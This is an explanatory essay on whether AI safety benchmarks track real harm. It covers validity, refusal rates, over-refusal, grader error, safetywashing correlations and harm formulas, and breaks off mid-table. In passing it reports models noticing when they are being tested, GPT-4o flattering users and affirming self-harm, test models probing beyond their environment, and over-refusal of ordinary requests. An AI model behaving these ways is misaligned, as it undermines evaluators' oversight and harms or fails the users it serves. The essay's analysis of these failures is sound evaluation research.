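# Whether AI safety benchmarks measure real risk reduction, and the role of proprietary safety metrics

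## What a safety benchmark measures and what counts as reducing risk

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models on some property related to harm. For example, a benchmark might contain four hundred requests that an assistant should refuse, a rule for marking each answer safe or unsafe, and a single percentage as the overall score. Developers of large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these scores when they release a model. Researchers use them to rank models, and governments have begun to issue guidance on producing them. Most people who read the scores want to know whether fewer people will get hurt, which the test did not measure.

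A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, meaning a structured test of a model. Other kinds include attacks on a model by human experts, and trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency issued alongside draft guidance in January 2026, describes benchmarks as a common tool that suits evaluators with limited time or expertise, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. "Safety metric" is a broader term for any number offered as a measure of safety, whether it comes from a test, live use or injury records. Testers use some of these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for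 a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The term "safety test" covers three different kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around the model hold when someone tries to get past them.

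*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A model that solves a problem in a capability test has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have been prompted badly. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the best a model can do.

Unlike with capabilities, more of a propensity is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes benchmarks for four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions outside one's knowledge). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) explains the method, which gives each task a lower and an upper bound on the tendency it calls for, whereas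 an ordinary capability model sets only a level of difficulty to clear. An AI system can therefore fail a task by being too cautious or too bold.

Testers usually probe safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that defeat a protection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but finding no failure is weaker evidence that it works, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could produce.

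The three kinds of result can differ for the same model. It may be able to write working malware, rarely do so unprompted, and have a filter that a patient attacker can bypass in an afternoon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports capabilities, safeguard tests and an assessment of the model's alignment (roughly, whether its behaviour fits what people intend) in one document, so a reader has to check which kind of result each number is. A more capable model can also be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may still be worse by a safety standard, because it can produce harmful outputs, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot.

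### Risk to whom, and from what

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for writing safety rules, has a similar definition that refers to harm to people. ISO 31000, a more general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most capable AI systems. Under the broader ISO 31000 definition, a company can reduce risk by protecting itself from lawsuits or bad press, even if it prevents no injuries.

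The probability of harm depends partly on exposure, meaning how often the hazardous situation arises in actual use, and benchmarks do not measure this. A benchmark's failure rate is the share of cases in which the model does what the test counts as unsafe. Because every item in a benchmark of dangerous requests is a dangerous request, this rate describes only what happens once the hazard is present. A plain failure rate also ignores severity, since it counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each.

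It also matters whether the model or the product has become safer. An AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, while an AI system, or product, combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface and content filters. A company can make its product safer by adding a better filter without changing the model. If it later publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters, anyone can download and run the model without that filter, so safety then depends on the model's own behaviour. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape Claude in the product, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. Those tendencies are worth measuring, but the tests don't show how the product behaves.

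A developer can make its model much safer and still barely reduce harm in society, because people who would misuse it can often get equally good help elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

### From a test item to an injury

A benchmark can test, for example, whether a model will help with phishing, which is sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. One prompt might be a request for an email that pretends to be from the recipient's bank. The model writes the email or declines, and a grader, often another language model, scores the output.

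A model's score on a test item can be misleading for several reasons. The model may have seen the item in its training data. The grader may pass an answer because it opens with a warning, even though it then supplies the requested email. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common and makes pre-release testing less reliable.

The next link is between a model's output in the test and its behaviour in use. A fraudster is unlikely to ask for a phishing email by name, but he might ask for a polite reminder from a security department, then a more urgent tone, then a line about suspending the account. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on single-turn exchanges, which cannot catch a request spread over several messages. Real products also add tools, memory and filters that the test may have left out.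 The link can also fail for users who intend no harm. According to the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed GPT-4o's strong tendency to flatter users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Then somebody has to act. The fraudster who gets his email may have had a usable template already, in which case the model changed nothing, or he may be a beginner who would otherwise have given up. Nobody can tell these apart by looking at the model's output. It takes a comparison with what similar people manage without the model. A refusal has the same ambiguity, since the man may simply open another chatbot. (When an AI agent acts by itself, deleting files or moving money, this link drops out and the model's output is already the act.)

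The last link is between the act and the loss. Spam filters stop some of the emails, most recipients delete the rest, and banks reverse some of the payments. Losses also vary in severity, from forty dollars for one victim to a pension for another. Much of what determines the outcome is outside the developer's control and can change even when the model doesn't.

A benchmark measures only the first link, and researchers have to infer the others. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a proxy, because researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. In their example, a toxicity score can halve without halving users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to outcomes. The score can still be useful. If a model gets better at declining phishing requests in every phrasing, and nothing else changes, harm from that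 model should go down. But the score can't show how far harm would fall or whether anything else changed.

A safety benchmark can be weak in two properties defined in measurement theory. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Predictive validity is the degree to which its results forecast what happens outside the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can reduce construct validity by encouraging evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a related property, external validity, which is whether results under test conditions generalise to real conditions.

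Both kinds of validity can also weaken over time. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Among models not trained on a phishing benchmark, a low failure rate may well correlate with good judgement about fraud in general. Once a developer trains a model against the benchmark, the rate can fall because the model has learned the style of the benchmark's requests, while the fraudster's polite reminder still works as well as before. Yu and colleagues cite the law as a reason to distrust fixed metrics.

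### Two invented cases

A model that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero on any benchmark that counts only harmful answers. It even fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of a safe system, one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Yet it is useless as a product, and worse than useless in some conversations. A person who writes about wanting to die, for example, may need warmth and directions to human help, as Business Standard reports from Anthropic's research on why refusal rates mislead. The model's effect on harm in society depends on where its users go next. If they move to a less careful chatbot, refusing everything has made things worse. The score comes much closer to measuring what it is supposed to measure for hazards such as detailed instructions on spreading a pathogen, because refusing every time is roughly what most people would want there.

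The other case combines real test results with invented usage figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and that the later Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 98.6%, which halved the failure rate from 2.8% to 1.4%. If the older model received 100,000 such messages a month, the newer one received a million, and the test rates held in real use, monthly failures would rise fivefold, from 2,800 to 14,000.

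Whether the fivefold rise in failures leaves society worse off depends partly on where the 900,000 additional messages would otherwise have gone. If they would have gone to a rival chatbot with a 5% failure rate, the rival would have produced 45,000 failures and the older Claude 2,800, so the move to the newer model cuts the combined total by about 70%. If those people would have called a friend instead, most of the 14,000 failures are new, but so are most of the 986,000 appropriate answers, some of which may have done good. The benchmark result is the same in each case.

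### How scores enter release decisions

Developers mostly connect tests to decisions through thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers some action when a model exceeds it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The thresholds in such plans are often evaluation results, because a company can measure those before release but cannot measure the eventual harm. According to the Singapore exchange, such assessments now determine whether systems that cost billions of dollars can be deployed.

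For some years the decision was fairly easy, because the models were weak. *Safety Cases* (2024) carefully sets out this reasoning as an "inability argument", which claims that a system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. A red team works out how users, or the system itself, might cause a disaster if all restrictions were removed. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer shows that the system fails the tasks even after extra training meant to help it pass. The conclusion also depends on premises that are harder to check: that the extra training brings out hidden ability, that the system will not gain the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it stands in for.

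The argument is attractive because it lets a developer skip many other questions. If a model cannot help build a weapon, its propensities, its filters and its number of users make no difference to that particular risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same structure to sketch an early safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting), but does not claim that the sketch would be good enough.

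Companies relied on a looser form of the inability argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, quotes Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR as saying that developers implicitly treated low benchmark scores as evidence of safety. By then the scores were no longer low. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's task of correcting faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that inability arguments would fail over the following year.

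He was about right on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In 2026 the Singapore exchange described multiple developers as unable to rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, and some as unable to rule it out for cyberattacks. These findings don't show that the models are dangerous in use. A high score on a biology test removes one reason to think a model is harmless, so the developer has to argue from the model's propensities and safeguards, for which evidence is harder to get.

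The older argument, from inability, is still used for some risks. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In mid-2026, the Singapore exchange still held that the relevant capabilities were growing but insufficient. Developers have to make this argument again for each new model.

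## Whether safety scores measure safety or something else

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from 13 November, acknowledges this and warns that good tests are hard to build. A test can mislead by measuring too little of safety, as when a benchmark counts refusals but ignores a response's other effects on the reader. It can also measure something other than safety, such as general ability, in which case the score rises with each larger model whether or not anyone has worked on safety.

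### What construct validity requires

Safety is a construct, the term psychologists use for something they infer from tests because they can't observe it directly, such as personality or intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs too.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Suppose a benchmark consists of four hundred blunt requests for suicide methods and counts how many the model refuses. It has face validity because it looks like a sensible test at first sight. Its content validity is poor because the tasks leave out important parts of the construct, such as questions from worried parents or novelists and messages that hint at a plan without naming it. Its ecological validity, or relevance to real settings,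 is also weak because people often express distress indirectly and over several messages.

Comparing a benchmark with other tests provides two more kinds of evidence. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they don't agree with those of tests of different constructs. The four hundred requests should rank models roughly as other self-harm tests do, but not as a mathematics exam does. *Quantifying construct validity* traces both criteria to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl.

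### When declining is the failure

Refusals are easy to count, which makes the refusal rate a tempting safety metric even for conversations with people in crisis.

Suppose someone tells a model that they have been thinking about ending their life and asks whether a certain number of pills would be enough. Answering the question may help them die. If the model replies that it can't discuss the subject, it passes a refusal test but offers the person no support. A better reply would withhold the answer, continue the conversation, and point to a crisis line or someone nearby. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure. This fits the company's definition of a safety evaluation, which measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be.

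*35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that the data company Scale AI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that, in 35% of its test conversations, they recognised a user's distress but gave no referral to help, such as a suicide hotline. The models tended to offer empathy instead, especially in longer exchanges. A refusal rate would not capture this failure, because the models neither refused nor supplied anything dangerous. The figure deserves some caution because the article is a news summary of the study, and its headline misstates 35% of conversations as 35% of chatbots.

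A refusal rate measures even less when the user requests nothing harmful. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, tested how 11 chatbots respond to people with a grievance. In The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice explains that much of the existing work on extremism concerned practical help, such as attack planning, propaganda and weapons. Her team wanted to know how a chatbot affects a person's motivation as it forms. A man who complains that his country has been stolen from him hasn't requested anything a model could refuse, so a chatbot could agree with him for an hour and still score well on a benchmark that counts refusals to give bomb recipes.

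A test that omits part of what it is meant to measure can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Tests of biological weapons risk mostly examine what a model knows or can explain, but an attacker also has to do physical work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, writes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks and give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter precautions, because the tests made the risk plausible.

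### Two errors that trade off

A model can fail by giving a harmful answer, or by refusing or hedging on a request it should have answered. Anthropic calls the first failure harmful compliance and the second over-refusal. A model that refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller, for example, is over-refusing. Ryan reports that for biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm, and says a flat refusal is rarely the right response.

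In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying for grants to measure both errors, too much caution and too little, in the same test. Otherwise a developer can improve one score just by making the model more or less cautious. Suppose a model complies with 50 out of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 20 out of 1,000 harmless ones. After further training, it complies with only 10 of the harmful requests, an 80% drop, but refuses 200 of the harmless ones. The model may be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and may simply refuse anything that sounds alarming. A second model that complies with 10 harmful requests and refuses 20 harmless ones is better at telling them apart, but a test with only harmful requests would give both models the same score.

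Over-refusal also affects people using deployed models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for biology, cyberattacks and the development of advanced AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi estimates that about 5% of ordinary queries trigger these filters, and says the older Opus 4.8 then answers instead. If one query in 10,000 were malicious (an invented figure), the filters would flag about 500 ordinary queries for every malicious one they could catch. thezvi still defends the choice, arguing that the realistic alternative was to withhold the new model altogether. A benchmark can measure how often filters flag ordinary queries and miss malicious ones, but not how many wrongly flagged queries are acceptable for each attacker blocked.

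Reporting harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately lets readers decide how to weigh them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has separate sections for requests that violate its rules, benign requests, ambiguous requests and longer conversations. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, instead introduces an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

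Counting both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused is a clear improvement on the refusal rate alone, but any single index requires a choice about how much weight to give each error. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 81% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 95%. A plain average gives both 90%. A hospital laboratory that stocks pathogens would probably prefer X, and a school that wants help with essays might prefer Y.

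### Long conversations

Anthropic notes in its engineering advice that most evaluations of earlier language models were single-turn, with one prompt and one response. Testers like these evaluations because they are cheap and easy to repeat. But according to Ryan, Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and still respond badly by the fifth.

Some of the difference is arithmetic. If a model fails on 2% of messages, and each response is independent of the others, it will fail at least once in about 18% of ten-message conversations (1 − 0.98^10). This calculation underestimates failures when a user is trying to wear the model down, because each message builds on what the model has already conceded. It can also overestimate how many conversations contain a failure, since a model that fails once in a conversation may fail repeatedly in that conversation and never in others.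 Only tests that use conversations of realistic length can show which happens.

Transluce, an independent research group, published such a test on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages, between users in a mental health crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better than the older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. The results would have looked much better if Transluce had tested only the obvious cases.

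Transluce also used anonymised insights from OpenAI and Anthropic into how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health to make its users more realistic, but those users were still simulated. Another problem is that most evaluators test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, whereas most consumers use an app. Transluce obtained special access from three developers to study how the two differ. In its guidance, Anthropic also tells researchers not to use the API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot.

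Making a test more realistic can make it less safe to run. Evaluators sometimes switch off a model's usual safeguards to see its underlying behaviour, and the model may then probe beyond the test environment. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. A sealed environment is safer, but it is less like the conditions in which an AI agent will work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that all its evaluations are proxies, since nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

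### Graders and chance

A thousand long conversations are too many for most teams to read, so testers often have a language model grade them. The grader's mistakes then become part of the score. Suppose a grader correctly flags 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. If 1% of the tested model's responses are harmful, the reported failure rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the reported failures will be grading errors. If a new version halves the real failure rate to 0.5%, the reported rate only falls to about 2.4%, and the developer might conclude that months of safety work had done very little.

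The error can also make the model seem safer than it is. Anthropic's guidance lists circular judging, in which a model grades itself or a closely related model, as a common fault in evaluations. Related models may miss the same faults, so a Claude grader could approve of the soothing but useless replies that Claude tends to write. Yet Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which the company's own models grade Claude's responses, with additional human review.

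These two positions are compatible if the human review is good enough. Anthropic advises researchers to compare the grader's marks with those of human experts, publish how often the two agree, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests using a different model as the grader. Agreement with human experts matters more than which company made the grader, because a rival's model can have the same blind spots after training on much of the same internet text.

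Even when every response is graded correctly, two scores can differ by chance. With 100 test cases, the fall from 2.8% to 1.4% in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests would mean about three failures against one, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases, it would mean 28 against 14. That gap is slightly more than twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so luck would be a poor explanation. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and at least 100 for complex multi-turn ones. A hundred conversations are enough to reveal a model that fails in a fifth of them, but too few to show that a rare failure has become half as common.

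Ryan reports that results can also change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the tester arranges the options. Anthropic therefore wants testers to document their set-up so that others can reproduce the result. It also recommends that measurement specialists design tests with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good response looks like. If developers have to prioritise, Anthropic wants them to define what they are measuring before they start, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty.

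This advice is sensible, and it comes from a company with plenty of experience of tests going wrong. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety. But the recommendations rest on experience and measurement theory, not on an experiment showing that tests built this way track harm better than others do.

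### How common the weaknesses are

Published benchmarks often lack evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for titles or abstracts that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

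About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmark developers often chose test items for convenience. About two in five benchmarks reused earlier data (the paper reports both 42.6% and 38.2%, under slightly different definitions). Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on past papers and still make mistakes with larger numbers. A safety benchmark built from well-known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) has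 a similar problem if attackers have moved on to new ones.

The review's percentages mostly describe tests of reasoning, programming and other abilities, because only 8.1% of the papers, or about 36, concerned alignment. A benchmark can also be valid even if its developers never defend its validity, so the review doesn't show that half of all safety benchmarks are invalid. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The sample stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including some that matter a great deal for release decisions. Still, Bean and colleagues have good reason to worry about weak benchmarks, since the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

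Their eight recommendations largely overlap with Anthropic's and include warnings about test items leaking into training data. They also say that authors should measure only the intended property, and should study the cases a model gets wrong to check whether those failures correlate with something the test wasn't meant to measure. For safety benchmarks, general ability is the obvious factor to check.

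### When the score follows general ability

Suppose a company trains a larger model, which scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark because it knows more. The company announces progress on truthfulness, and hence on safety, though all it did was make the model bigger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean misrepresenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Their method for finding benchmarks prone to this has three steps.

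They first made a table of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which included tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, so they rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

They then reduced each row to a single capability score with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers. Each benchmark gets a weight, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its results. The weights are set to spread the models' scores out as much as possible, subject to a fixed overall size. Model *i*'s score is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, where *B* is the rescaled table and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, known as the first principal component. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others,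 the score is close to an average. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This score captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results.

Finally, they tested the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. Spearman's method ignores the scores themselves and compares only the rankings. It gives 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

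ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Five invented models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On one safety benchmark they rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. On another benchmark they rank 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = −0.1. The models' capability ranks almost reproduce the first safety ranking but are no use for predicting the second.

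Five models are too few for a real study, because even if safety and capability were unrelated, a correlation of 0.9 or more would turn up by chance in 5 of the 120 possible rankings, or about 4% of the time. With 26 independent models, a correlation beyond 0.4 in either direction would turn up by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, so Ren and colleagues reasonably treat correlations below 0.4 as low. But models from the same family resemble each other, so 26 models carry less information than 26 independent ones.

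### What the correlations were in 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had a high correlation with capability. The results for chat models ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
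| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
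| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that two American college admission tests, the SAT and ACT, have a correlation of 81.5% in mathematics, and that their own capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. The second figure is too low a threshold for calling a benchmark a capability test, because the capability score averages out the quirks of individual tests, so most tests correlate more strongly with it than with each other. Since the score captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at roughly the square root of 0.708, or 84%. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability tests by this higher standard. Chatbot Arena, at 62.1%, overlaps with capability but may also measure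 something else to a considerable degree.

In these results, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but more prone to agree with the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge probably measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

Small design choices can decide what a benchmark measures. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, contains ambiguous questions that can lead a model to fall back on stereotypes. A second version, included for comparison, supplies the missing information. The ambiguous version had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and the second had one of 76.8%, because a model that reads well enough can find the answer in the text. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the second version as a safety metric.

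The Brier score shows how a safety score can measure something other than safety without any bad intent. It is used to measure calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, and lower is better. Suppose one model gives its answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the score also rewards being right. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score is fine for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

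All these figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They may not hold for the models of 2026, because the correlations can change as models and training methods do. Researchers built ANLI, a test of logical inference, around examples that fooled the best models at the time, so it may once have measured something distinct from capability. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again whenever developers adopt new training techniques.

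### From a high correlation to safetywashing

A high correlation supports a charge of safetywashing only if the capability score really measures capability. This assumption holds up fairly well. Among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots, the score had a rank correlation of 96.5% with the computing power used to train them. Computing power is a useful check because it doesn't come from any test. But the 12 benchmarks consist of questions and short texts to complete, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent that uses tools over many steps.

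The argument's next assumption, that a benchmark which ranks models by capability must be measuring capability, is weaker because safety scores and capability could rise together for another reason. If every company spent more each year on both computing power and safety training, newer models would be more capable and safer. The correlation would be high even if safety training caused all of the improvement in safety. Transluce's ranking alone can't show whether newer models did better in obvious crises because they were generally more capable, because developers had trained them for such conversations, or both.

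Safety may have improved even if a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. An agent that understands what a command will do is less likely to delete a customer's database by mistake, and the customer benefits whether this came from safety research or from a bigger model. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, then more capable models probably do get safer in that respect. But a company can't cite the higher score as proof that its safety research worked.

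Ren and colleagues care about this because they want researchers to work on problems that larger models alone won't solve. They call the goal differential progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond those that come with greater capability. This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but a buyer comparing two finished models may reasonably value safety whether or not it comes from greater capability.

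A model can also improve on one safety property while becoming more dangerous overall. Scores on the weapons benchmark in the table fall steeply as models become more capable, because the models know more that an attacker could use. thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on another powerful Anthropic model, reports the company's view that a model can be its most aligned yet and also have the most dangerous alignment failures. People give a better model more important work and watch it less closely.

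A strong negative correlation also means that a benchmark tracks capability. The biology part of the weapons benchmark has a correlation of −87.5% with capability, which makes its scores about as predictable from capability as QuALITY's. It measures a kind of capability, with the sign reversed because this kind is unwelcome. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing, and they are right in the sense that a company can't improve its score merely by building a bigger model.

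A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good either, as the paper acknowledges. Random scores would have a correlation near zero, and so might scores on a benchmark where every model does almost equally well, because small chance differences would determine the ranking. A bare refusal rate could also pass the check, since a small model can refuse everything as reliably as a large one, but it would still count refusing the person asking about pills as a success.

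A developer can better test whether safety work had an effect by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, giving only one of them the new safety training, and comparing their harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability. Ren and colleagues are aware of this remedy but doubt that it will hold as a norm. They argue that once a safety metric becomes popular, developers face strong pressure to improve their scores by any method that works, which often includes making the model more capable. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, such as the pure calibration measure.

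## From failure rates to estimates of harm

Because a failure rate covers only what happens once a hazardous request arrives, an estimate of harm has to combine it with four other terms:

expected harm = requests × prevalence × failure rate × chance that a failure does damage × average damage,

where prevalence is the share of all requests that are of the hazardous kind.

Most benchmark developers don't try to estimate the other terms. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Developers justify the levels in only 14 of those, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, they use their own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

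An estimate of total harm also needs a list of hazards to add up, and a hazard missing from that list adds nothing to the total, however common or severe it is. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 81% test only predefined, known risks, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and five cover problems that are well documented in other research but rarely treated as safety issues. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. These counts are only a rough guide to the field, because the team added benchmarks until new ones revealed no new patterns, rather than drawing a random sample.

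### Weighting failures by prevalence

Yu and colleagues show how to add prevalence using two public sources. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark with risk categories taken from regulations and company policies, supplies the refusal rates. The prevalences come from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, who gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their transcripts and collected over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The formula is

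calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, it gives these results:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Product | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
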